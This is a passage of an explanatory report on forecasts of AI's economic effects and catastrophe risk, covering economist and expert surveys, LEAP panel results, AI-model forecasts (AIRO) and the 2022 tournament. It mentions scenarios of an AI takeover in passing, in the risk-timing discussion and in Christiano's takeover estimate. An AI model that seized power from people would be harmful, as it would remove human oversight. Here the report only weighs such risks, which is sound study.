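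In May 2026, Shenk found no clear rise in American patents per researcher, and new drugs were taking as long as ever to get approved. Both figures could confirm a real acceleration only years after it began, so they are poor early warnings.

Early figures from inside AI companies could also be misleading. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, this would be the start of an infinite explosion under many models, but Ord shows that it is equally compatible with growth that never becomes infinite. He concludes that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion. They are still useful evidence, especially if they show how the gains and the generation time are changing.

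Outsiders can't see most of these figures. Companies publish some voluntarily, but none reports how it divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Anyone trying to estimate r properly would need that breakdown. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory. They think preparations have to come before an explosion, because it could move faster than governments normally make policy.

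## What economists and forecasters expect for growth, jobs and wealth

Growth models can produce anything from a barely visible gain to explosive growth, depending on how much work AI takes over and how soon. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and 14 co-authors examined which of these results informed people expect. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or think tanks ("AI experts" below), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

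Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, so their answers took more thought than those in most polls. But only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. Just two of the 69 economists came from the research team's list of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates, and the group was younger and more European than the economists invited. Karger and his co-authors reweighted the answers by experience and region, which changed the main results little. Reweighting can't correct for other traits that made some economists more willing to complete such a long survey about AI.

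### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more. The last four rows of the table give the average probability in each group.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Automated labs speed up work on solar cells and fusion parts | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
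| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Nearly all jobs of up to five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Business | Books a family holiday | Runs projects that last several days | Runs a company like a highly competent chief executive |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home, as fast as a person | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home |
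| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Economists therefore gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. Respondents estimated the chance that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the closest match.

The software part of the slow scenario had nearly come true before the survey closed, judging by METR's 12-hour figure for February 2026. Respondents whose expectations differed from the scenarios mostly expected faster progress in mental work like software and slower progress in robotics.

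Expectations may also have risen during the survey. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to LEAP, its recurring panel. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in Karger's sample. The samples differ, so the later date may not fully explain the gap.

### Forecasts for 2050

Most respondents expect capable AI and a fairly ordinary economy. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median economist forecasts growth of 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Growth averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. The forecast is still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger's team compared it with, which lie between 1.9% and 2.1%.

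The next table gives the economists' medians for 2050. In the first three rows, the brackets show the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance of a figure below that range and a one-in-ten chance of a figure above it.

| | Recent | No assumption | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.4% | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
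| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% (69.0–80.2) | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% (69.9–85.2) |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Median household income | $80,600 | $93,200 | $91,900 | $95,100 | $100,000 |

The forecasts for slow and moderate progress all fall well within the ranges for rapid progress. Someone who learned in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid would still have to allow for an economy much like today's, or one that grew twice as fast as the median forecast.

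Even the median forecasts for rapid AI progress have precedents. Fewer than 60% of American adults were in the labour force in the 1960s, before many women took paid jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939. But the range of forecasts extends well beyond the medians. Pooling all the economists' forecasts for rapid progress gives about a one-in-seven chance that labour force participation falls below 45% by 2050.

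If AI progress is rapid, AI experts expect growth of 5.3% a year by 2050 (2.3–9.3), which is more than economists expect. Superforecasters expect 4.0% (1.0–7.0) and the public 4.5% (2.5–7.1). Superforecasters are the most cautious group on wealth, expecting the richest tenth to hold 75% of it.

### Who would gain and who would stop working

The economists' answers imply that rapid progress would leave about 11 million fewer Americans in the labour force in 2050 than slow progress would (4.2% of 270 million adults). Karger and his co-authors round this to 10 million lost jobs. Not all of these losses would be involuntary, because some respondents expected people in a richer society to choose more leisure. Even if progress is slow until 2030, AI would have another 20 years to catch up, and one economist expected all three scenarios to reach the same level by 2050. The gap between the scenarios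 may therefore show the effect of getting advanced AI early, which is smaller than the effect of getting it at all.

The typical household would gain little from the extra growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts the 2050 economy 25% larger under rapid AI progress than when no particular pace of progress is assumed, but median household income only 7% higher. These figures are medians from separate questions and may not be fully consistent, but they suggest economists expect most of the extra income to go to people who are already well off.

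The economists expect white-collar jobs to stay at about 20% of the labour force under rapid progress, rather than collapse as CitriniResearch describes. They expect blue-collar jobs to fall from 13% to 8% and care and service jobs to rise from 46% to 57%. The white-collar forecast is strange, because in this scenario AI beats every freelance programmer and does the work of paralegals and bookkeepers. Superforecasters expect the white-collar share to fall to 16%. Karger's team also asked the economists which occupations would grow by 2030, and found no relationship between their answers and a standard measure of how much of each occupation's work AI can speed up.

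72% of the economists support paying for displaced workers to retrain, which they think would raise labor force participation by one percentage point in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Several doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid automation. Only 14% support a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, although the economists expect it to raise participation more than any other policy in the survey.

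### The respondents' reasons

The economists most often cited delay as their reason for expecting so little change. Many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which spread slowly. Others mentioned shortages of power, chips and data centres, or problems that AI would first have to offset, such as an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change. One economist feared that the gains would go to too few people to sustain demand.

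They are less sceptical than Acemoglu. Without assuming any particular course for AI, they expect growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to rise from 1.0% a year to 1.5% by 2050, an increase about seven times as large as Acemoglu's estimate. Many also noted that much of AI's contribution will come from buying more equipment, which raises output per worker but does not count as TFP.

Superforecasters relied mainly on past growth rates. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to think that AI would make scientific discoveries fast enough to outweigh the obstacles. One economist and one superforecaster entered growth of −100% as their 10th percentile to allow for a catastrophe, but these two answers have no visible effect on a median.

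### What the economists disagree about

Karger and his co-authors separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. They do this with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of the forecasts by source. They combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario and treat rapid progress as the other.

Suppose there are only two forecasters:

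| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Ben | 20% | 6% | 3% |

Each is also unsure about growth within either scenario, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Pick Anna or Ben at random, pick a scenario using that person's odds, and draw a growth rate from that person's forecast for it. Over many draws, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 3.58.
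2. Anna's and Ben's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounts for 1.5² = 2.25 of this.
3. Their own uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.80.
4. Their disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 0.51. Their forecasts are three points apart if progress is rapid and one point apart otherwise.
5. Their disagreement about the odds accounts for only 0.016. Each is 5 percentage points from their average odds, and the average forecasts for the two scenarios are about 2.5 points apart, so the contribution is 0.05² × 2.5².

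Steps 4 and 5 contain all the disagreement, and 97% of it is about the effects of AI. The economists' real forecasts of growth to 2030 look much the same:

| Source of the spread | Anna and Ben | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 63% | 79% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 22% | 5% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 14% | 16% |
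| Disagreement about the odds | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's great uncertainty rather than from disagreement among economists. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but nearly all of that share is economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

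Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add little growth. Weighting their median forecasts for 2025–2029 by their average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5%. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would increase the result only to 2.8%. LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the median probability and still forecast growth of 2.5% to 2030.

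The method can also give the opposite result. In an example from Karger, one forecaster expects growth of 8% if progress is rapid and puts the chance of that at 40%, while another expects 6% and puts the chance at 10%. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. Disagreement about the odds of rapid progress then contributes over three times as much as disagreement about its effects.

Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) had compared published estimates and reached the opposite conclusion, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham and Karger may each be right about the people they studied. Published forecasts of AI's contribution to growth run from 0.1% to 30% a year, as Shenk notes, and some come from people who expect AI far more capable than anything in the rapid scenario. Karger's economists mostly doubt that even the rapid scenario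 will happen.

The scenarios are also loosely defined. One respondent may take "rapid" to mean AI slightly better than people in 2030, while another may imagine superintelligence soon afterwards. The decomposition would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and his co-authors accept this but think the effect is small, because respondents' written reasons suggest that most of them read the scenarios similarly.

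### Whether 3.5% growth is too low

Growth of 3.5% seems very low for an economy whose machines can run companies, do years of research in weeks and repair plumbing. The American economy grew by 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973 without any of this. A growth model by the research group Epoch AI gives world growth of 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with several sources of delay included. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) get growth of 15% a year in their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

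Both models start from work that AI already does, while the survey's scenarios cover only what it could do. If progress is rapid, the economists expect generative AI to help with just 24% of working hours in 2030. The scenarios also count an ability that costs as much as a human professional, which would save a firm nothing. The forecast of 3.3% growth for 2025–2029 is therefore consistent with rapid progress, especially as AI might not reach the rapid scenario until the end of 2030.

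Slow adoption is a less convincing defence of the forecast for 2050. By then firms would have had almost 20 years to adopt the machines, which would surely have become cheaper, and the economists expect AI to help with 62% of working hours.

The survey asked about growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, but not in the 15 years between, when a boom would be most likely. The economists' other answers don't fit such a boom, although one of them did argue that AI would raise growth most while firms were adopting it. If the economy grew by 10% a year during those 15 years, it would become about four times as large, and growth of 3.5% afterwards would be quite reasonable. But total pay would also more than triple, even if workers' share of output fell from 55% to 45%, whereas the economists expect median household income to rise by 24%.

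Karger and his co-authors defend the forecasts mainly with the respondents' own reasons: slow adoption, bottlenecks and political trouble. They add that the population is growing more slowly than it did in the post-war boom, so 3.5% growth could mean faster growth per person than there was then. Two of the co-authors, Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, have worked on models of explosive growth, so the team knew the case for it well.

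The productivity J-curve is another defence, since official figures may miss part of the gain at first. But Chad Syverson, one of the economists who described the curve, told the Kent Clark Center that later figures would then overstate the gain correspondingly. The curve therefore helps explain a low number for 2030 much better than one for 2050. A more lasting problem is that GDP can miss free services and may even fall when AI makes something, such as a medical diagnosis, much cheaper.

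Karger's team concedes that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently beside the questions, which seems likely. The economists' forecasts make good sense for a world with excellent software, mediocre robots and cautious firms, which many of them probably had in mind, but they are hard to defend for the rapid scenario taken literally. AI experts were more willing to depart from past growth rates, and a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10% growth or more for 2050.

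### LEAP on growth, health and happiness

LEAP's February survey included 51 computer scientists, a group missing from Karger's sample. The table shows median forecasts for 2050 if progress is rapid, again with the 10th-to-90th percentile range.

| LEAP group | Annual growth | Labour force participation | Wealth of the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 4.0% (1.9–7.1) | 55% (49–61) | 80% (71–85) |
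| AI experts | 6.0% (2.0–10.1) | 52% (45–60) | 80% (71–90) |
| Computer scientists | 5.5% (2.4–9.8) | 50% (41–55) | 85% (75–92) |
| Superforecasters | 3.4% (0.9–6.6) | 56% (49–64) | 76% (67–84) |

A quarter of the computer scientists expected labor force participation of 30% or less, which would mean most adults were not working. In every group, the typical range for growth reaches well above the median, but only the AI experts' range extends past 10%.

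The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports the results of a later LEAP survey, from June and July 2026, on the benefits of AI. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many respondents doubted that new drugs would make the difference, because poverty and weak health systems are the main reasons these diseases still kill so many people. If they are right, AI would save most of these lives by making poor countries richer.

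Poor countries may not get much richer from AI, however. With rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Emerging and developing economies would grow by about 6%, roughly their rate in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty. The experts also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies and 11% in emerging and developing ones.

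The median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. That ten-year difference is nearly as large as the 13 years Americans gained between 1946 and 2023. Many respondents thought richer people would gain more of the added years.

The survey also asked how much money the average American chatbot user would want to give up AI for a month. The median expert said about $450 in 2026 and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Most of this value would not appear in GDP, which records what people pay. These figures are still poor evidence of a coming boom, because a few heavy users greatly raise the average. Experiments in 2019, with a somewhat different method, valued search engines at $17,530 a year, or about $1,460 a month.

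Forecasters do not expect AI progress to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advances. Respondents pointed out that the financial crisis and the pandemic had barely changed the score. Some thought the new wealth would reach too few people, or that AI would leave many without a sense of purpose. In Karger's survey, economists expected Americans to be slightly less satisfied in 2050 with rapid progress (6.5) than with slow progress (6.7).

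## What forecasters say about the size of AI's impact and the chance of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute directly asks its recurring panel, LEAP, how much AI will change society and how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity. A median growth forecast can't show how likely people think a disaster is.

LEAP began in summer 2025 and is due to run for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 97 researchers at think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also took part.

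LEAP's experts disagree with one another more than Karger's economists do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement accounted for about a sixth of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts.

At least one advance also came much sooner than the panel expected. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

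### How much AI will change society by 2040

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists to place AI's impact in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average probabilities for the top three levels. The first row of the table is the remaining probability.

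| Level | Comparable technology | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards ("technology of the decade") or something smaller | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Electricity ("technology of the century") | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Agriculture ("technology of the millennium") | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | The rise of humans ("technology of the epoch") | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts see a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, and about a one-in-three chance that it will matter more. An impact like electricity's is compatible with the ordinary growth economists expect, since no country had explosive growth while it electrified. An impact like agriculture's in only 14 years would be much harder to reconcile with a forecast of 2.5% growth.

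Experts and superforecasters had both raised their forecasts since summer 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Some participants changed their forecasts by more than one level, 15% upward and 11% downward.

The experts don't expect AGI especially soon. LEAP defines it strictly, as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median estimate is a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and 50% by 2050. The overall chance is therefore about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and 40% by 2050. The experts'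 combined probability for levels 9 and 10 by 2040 is 35%, so some of them probably think AI could become more important than electricity without meeting this definition.

The scale measures the size of the change, whether good or bad, so human extinction and the end of most disease could both count as level 10. On a separate question, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

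### The chance of a global catastrophe

In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, respondents estimated the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them.

| Assumption about AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
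| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts put the risk by 2050 or 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the risk by 2030 about twelve times as high. Rapid progress raises their median forecast of American cybercrime losses in 2031 by only about half, from $46 billion to $70 billion. The experts seem to think the pace of progress matters far more for the worst outcomes than for everyday harm.

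Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever become that large, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

The forecasts that assume nothing about progress imply a nearly constant risk of about 0.07% a year until the end of 2030, 0.09% a year over the following 20 years and 0.06% a year for the rest of the century. The case for a sudden takeover instead suggests that the risk would peak around the time AI overtakes people. Individual experts may well expect such a peak but place it in different decades, in which case the medians would smooth it out.

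LEAP also asked about catastrophes from any cause. The median expert gave a 10% chance of one by 2100 with no assumption about AI, and 15% if AI progress is rapid. Subtracting the AI-related risk leaves about five percentage points in both cases for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but the experts don't seem to expect advanced AI to make the world much safer from other dangers. Some doubted that anyone can separate AI-related risk from other risks, because they see AI becoming part of every route to catastrophe.

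### How the chance of rapid progress affects the total

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 is 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% otherwise. If p is the chance of rapid progress, then

overall risk = 5% × p + 1% × (1 − p) = 1% + 4% × p

The overall risk is 1.4% if p is 10%, 2% if p is 25% and 3% if p is 50%.

The experts' actual figure of 2% by 2050 implies a 25% chance of rapid progress, and their 0.3% by 2030 implies 24%. Both are close to the 23% that LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. However, LEAP asked what share of its panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match in 2030, so the 23% is not quite a probability. An expert who was sure that AI would end up near the border between moderate and rapid might expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The Institute corrected its report after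 readers pointed out the difference.

The figures for 2100 imply a 38% chance of rapid progress, because (5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.38. But the chance of rapid progress by 2030 can't depend on the end date of the catastrophe forecast. The discrepancy may arise partly because this calculation treats all progress that isn't rapid as slow. If progress is moderate until 2030, very advanced AI could still arrive by 2060, so the risk by 2100 is probably higher than the 2% for slow progress.

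Group medians also don't have to obey the formula, even if every member of the group does. Here are three imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk otherwise | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.55% |
| David | 20% | 20% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Ewa | 10% | 4% | 3% | 3.1% |
| Median | 20% | 5% | 1% | 3.1% |

Putting the first three medians into the formula gives 1% + 4% × 0.2 = 1.8%, but the median overall risk is 3.1%. The median chance of rapid progress is David's, the median risk if progress is rapid is Clara's, and the median overall risk is Ewa's, so the bottom row doesn't match any one person's forecasts. Each of LEAP's experts may also have been consistent, even where the group's medians are inconsistent with each other.

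### The chance of a smaller disaster

Forecasters think a smaller AI disaster is more likely than not. LEAP asked about an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%.

Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened at all, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance it would happen by 2031. For experts, the overall chance is therefore about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Panellists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and less often mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

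The median expert and the median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The American government came close on 12 June 2026, when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

### Forecasts by AI models

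The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), uses AI models as forecasters. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO reports the median forecast of the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

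| AI-caused global catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO's figures are about 1.5 times the experts' for 2030 and three times the experts' for 2050. They imply a yearly risk that is highest between 2031 and 2050, at nearly 0.3%, and about half that afterwards. Christiano's estimate for an AI takeover within one year is still hundreds of times AIRO's figure for a catastrophe in that time, though a takeover would not necessarily kill a tenth of humanity.

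The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Given the median, the other two must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5's forecast was well below the rest and closest to the human experts' forecasts.

AIRO also produces forecasts that assume AI improves faster than expected. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in six months would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a risk of 0.47% to about 0.67%. The Forecasting Research Institute justifies using AI models partly by their results on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill, where one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026.

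Four models from two companies are a small sample. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a similar question to 241 models, asking for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question specified no time frame, and the models had no web access. Their answers were surprisingly uniform, with a median of 10% and nine-tenths of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

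This agreement is weak evidence about the real risk. Surveys, experts or forecasters come up in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written. AIRO's models can also look up human forecasts, including LEAP's, so their answers aren't independent of the human ones either.

### The MIT panel's lower threshold

The most alarming survey figures come from the MIT panel of 272 experts, mainly because it counts much smaller events as catastrophes than other surveys do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

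An event counts as a catastrophe if it causes a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. The panel also gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and most of those who feared this were probably not thinking of a million deaths.

News reports can easily obscure this definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the top figures as a 20% chance of weapons or other harm from AI that "could kill millions", although financial damage alone would have met the definition.

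The threshold doesn't fully explain why LEAP's forecast is lower than the MIT panel's. LEAP's smaller disaster has the same $100 billion threshold and requires only 50 deaths, but LEAP's experts gave it about a 16% chance by 2031, while the MIT panel gave a single type of risk a 21.5% chance by 2030.

The survey's method may partly explain its high estimates of catastrophe. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and gave each level 20 points would have put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The experts also rated only risks in their own field, and people often choose a field because they are worried about its risks. The results are means, which a few very high answers can raise.

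Adding the 18 risks together would be a mistake because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they overlapped completely, it would be 21.5%, the chance of the likeliest risk. The panel did not estimate the combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer one.

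### Surveys of AI researchers

The latest surveys of AI researchers measure attitudes, so the best-known probabilities are still those from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Kauk's question to the AI models came from that survey. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Their answers varied far more than the models' did, with nine-tenths falling between 0% and 70%.

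Other researchers in the same survey answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. This should have been lower than the median for the broader question, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a specific danger probably raised the estimates by making that danger easier to imagine.

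Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises questions of this kind for directing attention to extinction. A University College London team avoided this by asking more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team reports that the answers were very different from warnings of extinction. This is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something that is already happening.

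The full paper on the London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026, but Tech Brew (2025) dates the survey itself to summer 2024, before the first reasoning models. At that time, 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the opposite. A newer survey suggests more concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

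People who attend events about AI risk give much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as the 2023 survey to an audience at Harvard University before the event began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The Harvard version asked about "unimpeded" AI development, which may have raised the answers, but the audience had also chosen to spend its time on this subject. A few researchers with experience at AI companies go as high or higher, up to 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

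### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best test of how much the choice of respondents matters, because different groups answered identical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who debated one another from June to October. It paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what others would say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

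| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that months of debate changed few minds. The experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been especially interested in the subject.

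In 2026, LEAP's experts gave much lower figures for the same kind of catastrophe, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, although AI had become far more capable. LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy researchers, while the 2022 figures come only from specialists in AI risk, so the lower figures don't show that experts became less worried. The two groups gave almost the same probability for 2030, but LEAP's forecast covers four and a half years and the tournament's covers eight, so LEAP's experts saw more risk per year in the near term.

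AIRO's figures (0.47%, 6% and 12.3%) are very close to those of the 2022 AI experts. This may be a coincidence, but the tournament is one of the best-known sources on the subject, and AI models may have learned its numbers.

The tournament's researchers also surveyed the public, and people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the survey used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The two versions may have come with different examples, so the format may not explain the whole gap. An Institute employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less sensitive to such changes, but the tournament didn't test this.

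### Changing one part of the question at a time

Most of these surveys differ in several ways at once. The table compares pairs of figures that differ in only one main respect.

| What differs | What stays the same | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | LEAP experts, by 2050 | 2% (a tenth of humanity dies) | 62% (50 deaths or $100 billion) |
| Threshold | AI experts in 2022, by 2100 | 3% (extinction) | 12% (a tenth of humanity dies) |
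| Deadline | LEAP experts, a tenth of humanity dies | 0.3% (2030) | 5% (2100) |
| Pace of AI progress | LEAP experts, a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | 2% (slow) | 10% (rapid) |
| Respondents | 2022 tournament, a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | 2.13% (superforecasters) | 12% (AI experts) |
| Type of average | AI researchers in 2023, extinction or disempowerment | 5% (median) | 16.2% (mean) |

One person could consistently give both figures in any of the rows on threshold, deadline or pace, because the two figures describe different events or rest on different assumptions. Someone who believes both the 62% and the 2% expects AI to do serious damage somewhere but thinks it will probably never kill a tenth of humanity. Only the table's comparison of respondents shows people disagreeing about the same event, and there the AI experts' figure is almost six times the superforecasters'.

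## What interest rates and share prices imply

Unlike people who answer surveys, investors lose money if their forecasts are wrong. Anyone who thinks a market price is wrong can bet against it, and such bets move the price, so economists often read prices as forecasts. In a January 2023 essay applying this idea to AI, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an example from 1954. After the American government announced hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, while shares in producers of radioactive metals hardly moved. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from this that the bombs contained lithium.

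No bond or share has a payout tied to AI transforming the economy, so researchers have to infer investors' views of AI from other prices. Chow and his co-authors use long-term interest rates, which depend on people's expectations about their future wealth and survival.

### Why both riches and extinction would raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2036 has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead by then has none. If many people save less and borrow more, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the simplest case,

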